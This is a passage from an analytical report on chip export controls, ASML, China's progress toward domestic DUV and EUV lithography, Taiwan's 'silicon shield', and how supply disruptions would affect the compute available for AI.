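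The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the MATCH Act by 36 votes to 8 in April, according to BillTrack50. In early December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a group of chip-export bills for the defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). But Senator Ruben Gallego said the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress takes office in January, supporters will have to introduce it again.

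The Dutch government objects mainly to the United States deciding what a Dutch company may export. In June, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains, partly to show Congress that further restrictions were unnecessary. Darroch (2026) reports in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* that Trade Minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to lobby in Washington. The Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, an unusual step according to Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026).

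### Do export controls gain more time than they cost?

Supporters of the controls want to slow China's progress in AI and military technology while the United States and its allies move ahead. FDD Action (2026), an American advocacy group, says the MATCH Act would deny China the equipment it needs to compete for AI leadership from 2027 onward. A delay of even a few years could matter a great deal if AI keeps advancing quickly.

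Opponents argue that the controls help Chinese equipment makers. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said in October that limiting sales would push them to build their own machines faster. Few chipmakers elsewhere would risk production on an unproven machine, but Chinese fabs that can't buy from ASML have much less choice.

China already wanted to be self-sufficient in chips when the Netherlands withheld the EUV licence. It had been spending heavily on its chip industry for years, and it would be unlikely to stop if the controls ended. The controls have probably made Chinese companies more determined and given local suppliers more customers.

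The case for controls is strongest for EUV, because a replacement would probably take about a decade to develop from scratch. Withholding EUV also costs ASML little at the moment, since other customers want more machines than it can build.

The case is weaker for new DUV machines. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion. A ban on sales would therefore do little to slow these two companies before about 2030. A ban on servicing would work sooner. IO+ expects yields in Chinese fabs to decline within 12 to 18 months without ASML's maintenance. But a servicing ban would also give those fabs an urgent reason to learn to repair the machines themselves.

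China provided about a third of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025. Dassen has warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent, or nearly €5 billion at the 2025 level. That seems high for servicing alone, so the figure may include lost machine sales. JP Morgan cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 percent because of the bill.

ASML could absorb a loss of that size, but it would have less money for research and expansion. Critics also call American policy inconsistent, because the United States lets Nvidia sell some advanced AI chips to China while pressing the Netherlands to stop selling older lithography machines.

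### China's controls on metals

China refines more than 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and produces nearly all of its gallium. It began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023, a month after the Netherlands published its first DUV rule.

| Chinese control | Started | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium | August 2023 | In force |
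| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on exports of dual-use goods to the US military | December 2024 | In force |
| Licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | April 2025 | In force |
| Licences for five more rare earths, and for foreign products that contain Chinese rare earths | Announced October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

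Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) gives the terms for gallium and germanium, and Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) covers rare earths.

China's October 2025 controls were the most direct threat to chipmaking. Its commerce ministry said it would decide case by case whether to approve exports of rare earths for making logic chips at 14 nm and below. It also planned to require licences for some foreign products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. This requirement resembled the American rules on foreign-made equipment and could have affected ASML's sales to customers outside China.

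China suspended these measures for a year in November 2025 as part of a deal between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. In return, the United States suspended a rule that extended its export restrictions to firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies. China therefore won a concession with the controls before most of them had taken effect. China has extended the suspension by only two months while the two countries negotiate a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026).

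**Rare earths** matter mainly to equipment makers. Dysprosium and terbium help strong magnets keep their force at high temperatures, and lithography machines use such magnets in the motors that move their stages. These magnets last for years, so a shortage would delay new machines long before it stopped existing ones. Thulium and holmium, both on the suspended list, are common in lasers with a wavelength of about 2 micrometres, the type that might replace the carbon dioxide laser in EUV machines. Yttrium, one of the seven metals that still need licences, is a more immediate concern for fabs, because it is used in the protective coatings on their etching equipment, which wear away.

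Makers of the lasers that send data through optical cables need **gallium**. Chipmakers deposit thin layers of silicon mixed with **germanium** to make advanced transistors, but they need very little germanium for each wafer. Chipmakers can outbid most other buyers and store both metals for years, so a short ban would probably not stop a fab.

China has other ways to put pressure on the Netherlands. In October 2025, after the Dutch government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. The plant packaged simple, cheap chips, but several carmakers could not replace them quickly and had to cut production. The Dutch government suspended the order that gave it this control in November.

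### Can ASML and TSMC disable the machines remotely?

In May 2024, Bloomberg cited unnamed people in reporting that ASML and TSMC could disable EUV machines if China invaded Taiwan. The sources said ASML had told Dutch officials it could shut the machines down remotely. Neither company has publicly explained how this would work or demonstrated it.

The claim is plausible, because software controls every part of an EUV machine and ASML can service its machines remotely. But an invader might cut the fab's outside connections before anyone sent the command. ASML could avoid this problem by setting the machines to stop unless they regularly received permission to run, but then a network failure or a hacker might also stop them. There is no public evidence that ASML has set its machines up this way.

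A remote switch would matter mainly in the first weeks of an invasion, because the machines would gradually stop anyway without ASML's parts and engineers. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would make the company's fabs inoperable, because they depend on constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. China could still take the machines apart and study them, even if they no longer worked.

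### The silicon shield

The journalist Craig Addison popularised the term "silicon shield" around 2000 for the idea that Taiwan's chip industry protects it from attack. The argument rests on four premises:

- China needs the chips that Taiwan's fabs make.
- A war would destroy the fabs or leave them idle.
- China's leaders care enough about this loss to avoid a war.
- Other countries, above all the United States, would fight to protect the fabs.

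**China depends less on Taiwan's fabs** for AI chips than it once did. US rules have cut Huawei off from TSMC since 2020, and since late 2024 they have stopped TSMC from making most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations essay by Sherry Hsiao, reports that Chinese regulators are considering whether to stop companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance from using any foreign foundries. China still buys many other Taiwanese chips for the phones, computers and other electronics its factories make. A war would therefore still harm China, but its AI industry would have less to lose than America's.

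This difference could even make an attack more attractive. If the United States relied on Taiwan for its AI chips and China did not, an attack that stopped the fabs would set back China's main rival. So export controls that slow China's AI industry may also weaken one of China's reasons not to attack Taiwan's fabs.

**War would stop the fabs** even if it didn't damage them. Pham and Scholten (2026) argue in *The Chain of Peace* that this is the real deterrent to an invasion. They write that China would have a reason to seize TSMC if the company could make chips using only Taiwanese inputs. Because TSMC depends on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American design software, China would capture factories it could not run. The evidence on spare parts and EUV resist supports the claim that China could not run them.

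The argument is less convincing for a blockade, because China could lift it if Taiwan made concessions. The fabs would lose output during the blockade, but China would not have to accept losing them permanently.

How much China's leaders would care is the most uncertain part. The Council on Foreign Relations essay argues that Beijing wants Taiwan for reasons unrelated to its economic value, and that Xi has tied his legacy to bringing it under Communist Party rule. China claimed the island long before TSMC opened in 1987. By then it had also gone decades without invading, so chips can't be the only reason for peace. The difficulty of crossing the Taiwan Strait and the risk of war with the United States are at least as likely to explain it.

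In their own research, Pham and Scholten find that economic ties still deter military conflict, but that the kind of goods countries trade matters more than the amount. They point out that trade did not prevent Russia from invading Ukraine, and that Russia redirected its energy exports to other buyers. China could not replace ASML as easily. But a pattern across many countries can't show whether a particular leader would give up a long-held territorial aim to keep access to chips.

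Pham and Scholten also discuss the political scientist Dale Copeland's theory that trade discourages war only if leaders expect it to continue. If they expect to lose access anyway, they have less reason to keep the peace. Japan attacked Southeast Asia in 1941 partly to secure oil after the United States cut off its supply. China couldn't seize working chip production the way Japan seized oil, but the theory still suggests that permanent controls deter less than a threat to impose them.

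**Whether other countries would fight for Taiwan** depends mostly on the United States, which has no treaty obligation to defend it. But the US economic interest in Taiwan has grown: Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply-chain partners there, and OpenAI has turned to TSMC to make its first chip, Jalapeño. The Council on Foreign Relations essay recommends that Washington use this dependence to persuade both Americans and Beijing that stability in Taiwan matters.

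Many people in Taiwan worry that moving fabs to Arizona will make the United States less willing to defend the island. Goldstein (2026) warns in *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* that TSMC's huge investment could instead give the United States a larger economic interest in Taiwan and draw it into a war with a nuclear power. In his view, protecting chip factories could never justify that risk.

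The two effects may occur at different times. For the next few years, the Arizona fabs will deepen the partnership while the United States still depends on Taiwan for most of its advanced chips. If American fabs could eventually meet most of the country's needs without relying on TSMC's engineers in Taiwan, the economic reason to intervene would weaken.

Chips still give the United States a better reason to prevent a war over Taiwan than to join one. Fighting would probably stop the fabs no matter who won, so American forces could not count on saving the chip supply by defending the island.

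Some strategists would make the loss certain. In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invaded. But if the fabs would stop without foreign suppliers anyway, destroying them would add little to the deterrent, and Taiwan would lose the industry it would need for its recovery.

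## Can China make advanced chips without ASML's EUV machines?

Chinese fabs have never had EUV machines, but SMIC, the country's largest foundry, makes 7 nm-class chips with immersion DUV machines, which also come from ASML. Huawei uses these chips in phones and AI accelerators. They cost more and hold fewer transistors than TSMC's newest chips. Chinese companies are now building their own DUV and EUV machines, but as of early December 2026, there was no public evidence that a Chinese EUV machine had printed a working chip.

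### How SMIC makes 7 nm chips with DUV

SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips by 2022. It makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor on N+3, its latest process in mass production. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), who took the chip apart at SemiAnalysis, found that its tightest metal wires have a pitch of 32.5 nm. That is about 10 percent tighter than in Intel's Panther Lake, which Intel makes with EUV.

Doubling the lines from an immersion exposure gives a pitch of 40 nm at best, so SMIC needs quadruple patterning to reach 32.5 nm. It can start from ridges 130 nm apart, which an immersion machine prints easily. Depositing and etching the films evenly afterwards is hard, as is cutting the resulting stripes in the right places.

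N+3 is less advanced than Intel's process despite its tight wiring. Epoch AI puts N+3's density at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half that of the TSMC process Nvidia uses for Rubin. Ahmad and Wagner compare N+3 with TSMC's N6, an improved 7 nm process that uses EUV on several layers. SMIC also saved space by changing the circuits. According to Tom's Hardware, SMIC probably used fewer fins (the upright strips of silicon that carry a transistor's current), put electrical contacts directly over the gates and packed neighbouring cells closer together.

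TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* found SMIC's N+3 process significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung, although some reports call it a 5 nm process. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to be about 20 percent denser than N+3 and to appear in Huawei's accelerators in late 2028. That would bring SMIC roughly to the 5 nm level eight years after TSMC.

### What the extra steps do to yield and cost

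Suppose multi-patterning adds 20 steps to a process, and each one ruins 1 percent of the chips that were still good. The share that survives all 20 is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

or 82 percent. If the process would otherwise have had a yield of 60 percent, it now has a yield of 49 percent. Each working chip costs 22 percent more, even before SMIC pays for the extra steps.

The problem grows with each new node. TSMC's 5 nm process has up to 14 EUV layers, and replacing all 14 with three or four DUV exposures each would add 28 to 42 exposures. At the same 1 percent loss per exposure, 66 to 75 percent of the chips would survive. Real losses are less regular. Tom's Hardware points out that the yield of the wiring layers can drop suddenly once alignment errors exceed what the design can tolerate.

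SMIC does not publish its yields, and the best-known estimates are old. In early 2024 the Financial Times reported that SMIC charged 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC for comparable 5 nm and 7 nm processes, and that its yield was less than a third of TSMC's. A year later the newspaper put the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator at close to 40 percent, double the yield a year earlier. Both reports relied on unnamed sources and came out before N+3 was in use.

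Huawei's designs also suggest that yield is still a problem. The 910C has two processor chips of about 665 mm² each, while its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI thinks Huawei made them smaller to improve yield, because many of the 910C's chips came from TSMC and the 950 depends much more on SMIC. If defects fall at random, the yield is

yield = e^(−chip area × defects per unit of area)

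For illustration, if a wafer had 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 percent of the larger chips and 45 percent of the smaller ones would work. A wafer has room for about 80 larger chips or 143 smaller ones, so SMIC would get about 21 working large chips or 64 working small ones per wafer.

### How many AI chips can Huawei make?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend accelerators in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. It reached this figure by adding up the memory Huawei could get.

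| Accelerator | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | stockpiled Samsung HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

On paper, these accelerators could match the computing power of 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, an accelerator from 2022. That is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's own output in 2026, which will equal about 23 million H100s. Huawei's production plan was smaller than Epoch AI's estimate. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported in 2025 that the plan called for 1.6 million processor chips in 2026, enough for 800,000 accelerators with two chips each.

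Huawei's earlier accelerator output is weak evidence of what SMIC can make. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped about 507,000 accelerators in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, but also that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor chips made by TSMC. That stockpile could have supplied all of those accelerators, even if each contained two chips.

It is less clear whether processors or memory limit Huawei now. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be able to process 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below in 2026, and 80,000 in 2027. At the yields in the example above, Huawei would need about 6,000 wafers a month for the 1.5 million accelerators, even if SMIC made every processor chip. That is a tenth of the 2026 capacity, which supports Epoch AI's view that HBM is the main limit.

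Advanced wafers are also in short supply in China. Fifteen companies are competing for SMIC's 7 nm capacity, which constrains Chinese AI chips more immediately than design capability does, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026). SMIC used 93.7 percent of its total capacity, including older processes, in the second quarter of 2026 and was raising prices, according to *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026). Huawei may still get most of the advanced wafers it wants, leaving its smaller rivals short. But if SMIC's real capacity or yield is well below the estimates, a shortage of processors could limit Huawei too.

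Chinese memory makers are expanding production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) quickly, but from a low base. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would equal about 1 million H100s, or 1 percent of Nvidia's. In an optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI estimates the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s, still less than Nvidia's output in 2026.

Huawei is trying to make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its newest system links up to 8,192 accelerators, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. This helps with work that software can divide neatly, but data still has to cross slower, shared connections to reach distant chips. Huawei is also developing LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits to fit more transistors in the same area. In October 2026, it introduced phone processors that use the technique, but Epoch AI does not expect LogicFolding in Huawei's Ascend accelerators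 until 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to stack much denser chips.

### China's first immersion machines

All of China's 7 nm and 14 nm production used ASML's DUV machines as of early 2026, according to Patel. Chinese fabs can therefore make these chips without EUV only as long as they can keep those machines running or replace them.

In July 2026 The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun mass-producing immersion DUV machines. A source told Reuters the company was Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group (The Straits Times, 2026, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*). It reportedly plans to deliver about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 to SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT (James, 2026, *China begins mass production of homegrown immersion chipmaking machines in major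 breakthrough*). ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion machines in 2026.

The Chinese machines reportedly still lag behind ASML's (Evertiq's *Kina inleder serieproduktion av egen DUV-litografiutrustning* (2026)), but they could still be useful to a fab. Many of the chips in cars and household electronics need only a single exposure per layer, and every Chinese machine that prints those layers frees an ASML machine for harder work. To make 7 nm chips itself, a Chinese machine would need very good overlay, because quadruple patterning and the cuts that follow leave little tolerance for misalignment.

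Huawei is central to this effort. It is investing in companies across the lithography supply chain and helping them get their machines into fabs, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the newspaper that Huawei has "a project management role in China's DUV push". Huawei's involvement could help overcome fabs' reluctance to risk production on an unproven machine. It buys chips from SMIC and runs its own production lines, so it can provide a place to test new machines that might fail.

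SMIC and Huawei are testing an immersion machine that Yuliangsheng, another Shanghai company, helped develop. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a Yuliangsheng machine, so the trials have gone on for at least a year. It is not clear how this machine is related to the ones Aishengna is said to be producing.

The Yuliangsheng machine uses projection lenses from ZEISS, according to the Financial Times. ZEISS says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. If both statements are true, the lenses probably came from older ASML machines or through intermediaries. China could build a few machines that way, but not hundreds, because nobody is making new lenses for them. The reported use of ZEISS lenses also suggests that Chinese companies could not yet make good enough lenses when they designed the machine.

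Forecasts for Chinese DUV differ by several years. In June 2026, a month before the news of mass production, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expected China to have immersion machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Patel had said in March that China would "for sure" have fully domestic DUV by 2030, and guessed that it might then build around 100 machines a year. Production would have to grow by about 70 percent a year to reach that level from 20 machines in 2027.

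The July reports make Patel's date look more likely, but five machines do not yet amount to commercial-scale production, and a machine with German lenses is not fully domestic. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist and professor at Hanyang University in Seoul, said that China had announced a 193 nm lithography machine a few years earlier but that he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production (Jo, 2026, *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*).

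### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that Chinese scientists had completed a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. Two people with knowledge of the project said the machine was producing EUV light but had not yet made working chips. It nearly fills a factory floor and is many times larger than ASML's machines, because the team could not match their power at the same size.

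Former ASML engineers built the prototype by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. Many were Chinese-born and recently retired, and some worked under false names. One recruit, Lin Nan, had been ASML's head of light-source technology. His team at a Shanghai research institute filed eight EUV light-source patents in 18 months. Reuters' sources said reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. Harry Collins similarly found that laboratories could copy a new laser only with help from people who had already built one.

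The team salvaged some parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the real buyer. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble lithography components while a camera films each desk.

The prototype's main weakness is its optics. A research institute in Changchun has fed EUV light into the optical system, but the mirrors still need a lot of work, and the team has struggled to get any comparable to ZEISS's.

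All of this comes from unnamed sources, and nobody outside the project has published measurements from the machine. But the account is detailed and less flattering than an official announcement would have been. Reuters' sources said the prototype was crude and the government's deadline was too optimistic.

Huawei has since publicly confirmed part of the story. Richard Yu, who runs its consumer business, told foreign journalists in late September 2026 that China was developing EUV machines but still relied on DUV. Huawei published a summary of the discussion in October (IT之家's *余承东：EUV光刻机是制造先进芯片的关键，国内目前正在研发* (2026)). Yu did not say that Huawei itself was building a machine, or how far anyone had got.

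### A 15-watt light source

In October 2026 Langdao Silex, a Shanghai start-up founded in 2024, showed a prototype EUV light source at an industrial fair. Like ASML's source, the prototype uses a laser to make plasma. The company advertises an output of more than 15 W and says 90 percent of the components are Chinese.

| | Langdao Silex prototype | ASML |
|---|---|---|
| Drive laser | 1 kW | over 20 kW |
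| Laser energy converted to EUV light | over 2% | 5 to 6% |
| EUV output | over 15 W | 250 W in 2017, 600 W now |
| Continuous operation | over 100 hours | over a year between collector changes |

The Langdao figures are the company's own specifications, as reported in HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai EUV fényforrás prototípust mutattak be* (2026). EconoTimes could not verify that the model on display was the one specified (*Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai*, 2026). The last row compares different things, because ASML's sources also stop for other repairs between collector changes. Even so, four days is a short run for a machine that a fab expects to use around the clock.

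ASML's sources produced 10 W in 2011 and took another six years to reach 250 W. By that measure, Langdao, at 15 W, is about 15 years behind. The real gap may be larger, because ASML quotes the power that enters the scanner, while Langdao's figure is probably the power leaving the plasma. A 1 kW laser with a conversion efficiency of 2 percent produces only 20 W of EUV light in total. In the ASML system that Fomenkov and colleagues described, only about a fifth of the light leaving the plasma reached the scanner. The same losses would leave Langdao with 3 W.

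Even if all 15 W entered a scanner with ASML's optics, a standard test wafer would need almost seven minutes of exposure. The machine could print at most nine wafers an hour, compared with 230 for ASML's current model. At 3 W, each wafer would take over half an hour. *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (Shilov, 2026) reports that ASML is concentrating on 1,000 W sources for its future machines.

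A weak source can still be useful for inspecting masks or testing resist, and Langdao says it is developing a more powerful one. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, names output power and long-term stability as the main obstacles. Ahn said Esol, a South Korean company that makes EUV sources for inspection, could also claim to have developed a light source and printed a pattern with it, but that this would mean little for commercial chip production.

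### From a light source to a factory

Besides a light source, a scanner needs extremely precise mirrors and stages. Small losses at each mirror compound. If each of the eleven surfaces between the source and the wafer reflected 60 percent of the light instead of 70, the wafer would receive less than a fifth as much. The Chinese source would then have to be more than five times as powerful as ASML's to print at the same speed.

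China would also have to develop its own EUV mask blanks and resist, or buy them from Japan, which already restricts exports of chipmaking equipment.

A scanner that prints a working chip is still a long way from volume production. SMIC could demonstrate the machine with the best chip from a hundred wafers, but a fab needs most chips on every wafer to work, week after week. Patel says ASML had EUV working in some form in the early 2010s but needed another five to seven years of "production hell" to make the machines accurate and reliable enough for a fab.

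SMIC would also need more machines if each one were slower. Suppose it wanted to process 60,000 wafers a month with 14 EUV passes each, as in TSMC's 5 nm process. At 75 wafers an hour and 90 percent uptime, which Patel assumes for ASML's machines, it would need about 17 machines. At nine wafers an hour and the same uptime, it would need more than 140.

China might accept much worse EUV machines than TSMC would, because a state-funded fab doesn't have to make a profit. It could use a few slow EUV machines for the most difficult layers and DUV for the rest. China could then make useful chips before its EUV machines are good enough for a commercial fab, but only in small numbers.

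### When will China have EUV?

Forecasters disagree partly because some are predicting a first chip and others a machine that a fab can rely on.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government (Reuters) | Working chips from the prototype by 2028 | An official target |
| People close to the project (Reuters) | Working chips by 2030 | Direct but anonymous knowledge |
| Patel | Working machines by 2030, but few of them | ASML's history, China's money and engineers |
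| Langdao Silex staff (EconoTimes) | Mass production of a light source in 2029 to 2031 | The company's own prototype |
| Epoch AI | Advanced Chinese lithography probably after 2030 | An assumption in its forecast of Huawei's output |
| Experts cited by Jo | Probably no viable machine before about 2036 | The gap between Langdao's source and commercial ones |

The early dates rest mostly on the Shenzhen prototype. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that Chinese EUV was certainly feasible and "just a question of timeline", because China could learn from machines that already exist. He would consider it meaningful progress if the light source were powerful, reliable and clean enough, but nobody has publicly shown that it is.

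The later dates are based on Chinese companies' weak performance so far. Kim Hyung-joon, an emeritus professor at Seoul National University, said state-backed projects are under pressure to produce results, and that publicising a prototype can attract funding. Ahn thinks the announcements may also be meant to persuade the United States and its allies that export controls are pointless. But Langdao's light source is a poor guide to the Shenzhen project, which is secret, has far more people and may have a much stronger source. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in April 2025 that China would need "many, many years". He knows the difficulties well, but he may not have known that the Shenzhen prototype already existed.

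ASML's history gives a rough check on China's timeline. ASML told Reuters that it built its first working prototype in 2001. It shipped prototypes to two research centres in 2006, and the first product with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, 18 years after the first prototype and 13 years after those shipments. If China needs half as long, counting from early 2025, it would reach volume production between 2031 and 2034. The later date seems the better guess, because the Shenzhen machine had not printed a working chip when Reuters described it, and China still lacks a mirror supplier comparable to ZEISS.

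It is therefore plausible that China will make a first working chip with its own EUV machine by about 2030, but it is unlikely to have enough of these machines to matter for AI before the early to mid-2030s. Until then, SMIC will have to keep adding DUV steps, and Chinese AI companies will depend on SMIC's chips, stockpiles and whatever Nvidia is allowed to sell them.

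## What would a disruption do to the compute available for AI?

If every fab stopped tomorrow, data centres could keep running the AI accelerators they already have. A disruption would therefore stop AI compute from growing long before it reduced the amount available.

The lost growth can still be very large. Suppose total AI compute grows 2.5-fold a year, so for every 100 chips at the start of a year, another 150 arrive by the end. If a disruption removes 90 percent of one year's new chips, only 15 arrive. The total still grows by 15 percent, to 115, but that is 46 percent of the expected 250.

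The supply of chips in the second year depends on what happened to the factories. Without the disruption, another 375 chips would have arrived, bringing the total to 625.

- If the factories make all 375, the total reaches 490, or 78 percent of the expected amount.
- If they have fallen a year behind and make 150, it reaches 265, or 42 percent.
- If they are still shut and only 15 chips arrive, it reaches 130, or 21 percent.

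### How long old chips would last

Some chips fail each year. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100s, faulty processors and memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had been permanent, Meta would have been losing chips at a rate of 9 percent a year, but it could probably repair or restart some of them. With losses of 9 percent, the total in the example would end the first year at 106 instead of 115. The total would shrink that year only if more than 15 percent of the original chips failed or went out of use. With no new chips and losses of 9 percent a year, about three quarters of the original chips would still be working after three years.

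Owners usually retire chips because newer ones do more work for the same money, and a shortage removes that reason. Patel puts the cost of owning and running an H100 at $1.40 an hour over five years. If newer chips were plentiful, he would expect the H100's hourly rental price to fall from $2 in 2024 to $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. Instead, some AI companies had agreed by early 2026 to pay up to $2.40, because new chips were scarce and better AI models had made each old chip more useful.

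Electricity costs would not force owners to switch off old chips. An H100 uses about $1,000 of electricity a year and earns over $15,000 in rent, according to Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026).

### Four disruptions compared

How soon AI companies notice a disruption depends on which stage of production it hits. Epoch AI estimates that designers sell a finished accelerator about ten weeks after the fab completes its logic wafer, and about eight weeks after packaging begins. EUV machines come much earlier in the process, so their absence would take longer to affect sales.

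The last column of this table applies the example of 2.5-fold growth to the first year in which new chips are missing. It assumes that AI loses the same share of production as other products. The losses and times are rough estimates.

| Disruption | When sales of AI chips begin to fall | Share of new chips lost | Time to recover | AI compute after a year of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new EUV machines for a year | after about a year | about 20% | several years | 88% of expected |
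| No servicing of EUV machines | after several months | 34 to 59% by the end of the year | months, once servicing resumes | 75 to 86% |
| Taiwan cut off | within two or three months | about 90% | 3 to 5 years or more if the fabs are lost | 46% |
| South Korean memory cut off | after about three months | about 79% | 2 to 4 years if the fabs are lost | 53% |

If ASML stopped delivering EUV machines at the start of 2027, the supply of chips would not be affected for about a year. Chipmakers would still be installing machines delivered in late 2026. Installing a machine may take six months, making a wafer about three months, and packaging and selling the chips another ten weeks.

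Chipmakers would end 2027 with roughly 315 to 365 EUV machines instead of 400 to 450. The missing 85 machines would be about a fifth of the total but slightly more than a fifth of capacity, because new machines are faster than old ones. Upgrades to existing machines could make up some of the lost capacity. ASML plans to run its factory at full capacity, so it could not easily build the missing machines later. As the installed base grew, the missing machines would be a smaller share of the expected total, about 11 percent by the end of 2030.

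If ASML's engineers stopped servicing chipmakers' machines, the number still working would fall. How fast is a guess, because nobody outside the industry knows how many spare parts fabs hold. If a tenth of the working machines stopped each quarter and nobody could repair them, 66 percent would still work after a year. If a fifth stopped, 41 percent would. Chipmakers would also struggle to install new machines, because they need ASML's engineers for that too. But production could recover fairly quickly once the engineers returned, since the machines would still be in place.

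Losing Taiwan's fabs and packaging plants would do the most damage. The ten weeks between finished wafer and sale would give little protection, because TSMC packages most AI chips in Taiwan and wafers that had left the fab would still be stuck on the island. Customers could count only on accelerators already shipped abroad.

Nvidia's accounts suggest how large the stock of finished chips might be. In January 2026 it held $8.8 billion of finished products, valued at what they cost to make. Epoch AI attributes 70 to 80 percent of Nvidia's inventory to AI processors, which implies $6 to 7 billion of finished AI processors. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together spent about that much on components every six or seven weeks in 2025. But Reuters reported that the stock included about 700,000 chips probably meant for China.

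Chips also have to go into servers, and many server makers are Taiwanese. AMD's Helios system, for example, relies on Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

Patel thinks that without Taiwan, Intel and Samsung might supply 10 or 20 GW of AI compute a year by the end of the decade. That is 90 to 95 percent less than the 200 GW he estimates would be possible if every EUV machine made AI chips. If AI got 30 percent of machine time, it would have 62 GW, and the loss would be 68 to 84 percent. The loss would be larger at first, because designers would need time to adapt their chips to Intel's and Samsung's processes.

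Losing Taiwan would also make it harder to build new fabs elsewhere. Patel points out that chipmaking machines contain many Taiwanese chips. Few of these are very advanced, so ASML could probably replace them, but it would compete with carmakers and other manufacturers for the replacements.

**South Korean memory.** SK Hynix and Samsung make about 79 percent of HBM, which has to be ready when packaging begins. Epoch AI assumes that the raw materials Nvidia held for AI processors were mostly HBM. Those materials were worth at most about $3 billion, or three and a half weeks of world HBM supply at the late-2025 rate. Nvidia's stock would last somewhat longer than that, because other companies use part of the world supply. Packaging and testing take another eight weeks, so sales of accelerators would start to fall after about three months.

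TSMC could keep making processors during this time, but most of them would have to wait for memory. If war caused the loss, Samsung's Korean logic fabs would probably stop as well.

### Moving capacity from phones and computers

When a disruption removes only part of the world's chip production, AI companies can try to get a larger share of the rest. If AI used 25 percent of EUV capacity and 20 percent of that capacity disappeared, AI could keep its full amount if other users took 27 percent less.

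AI companies could usually outbid phone makers for wafers. In an example from Epoch AI, an AI processor that Nvidia sells for $40,000 costs about $5,000 to make, excluding Nvidia's and TSMC's profits. Nvidia could therefore pay far more for its wafers and still make money.

But contracts and chip designs would slow the change. Patel expects TSMC to trim Apple's 2 nm orders rather than drop Apple, because most AI chips designed for that node are more than a year away. Designers must redesign an existing 3 nm chip before it can be made on a 2 nm production line.

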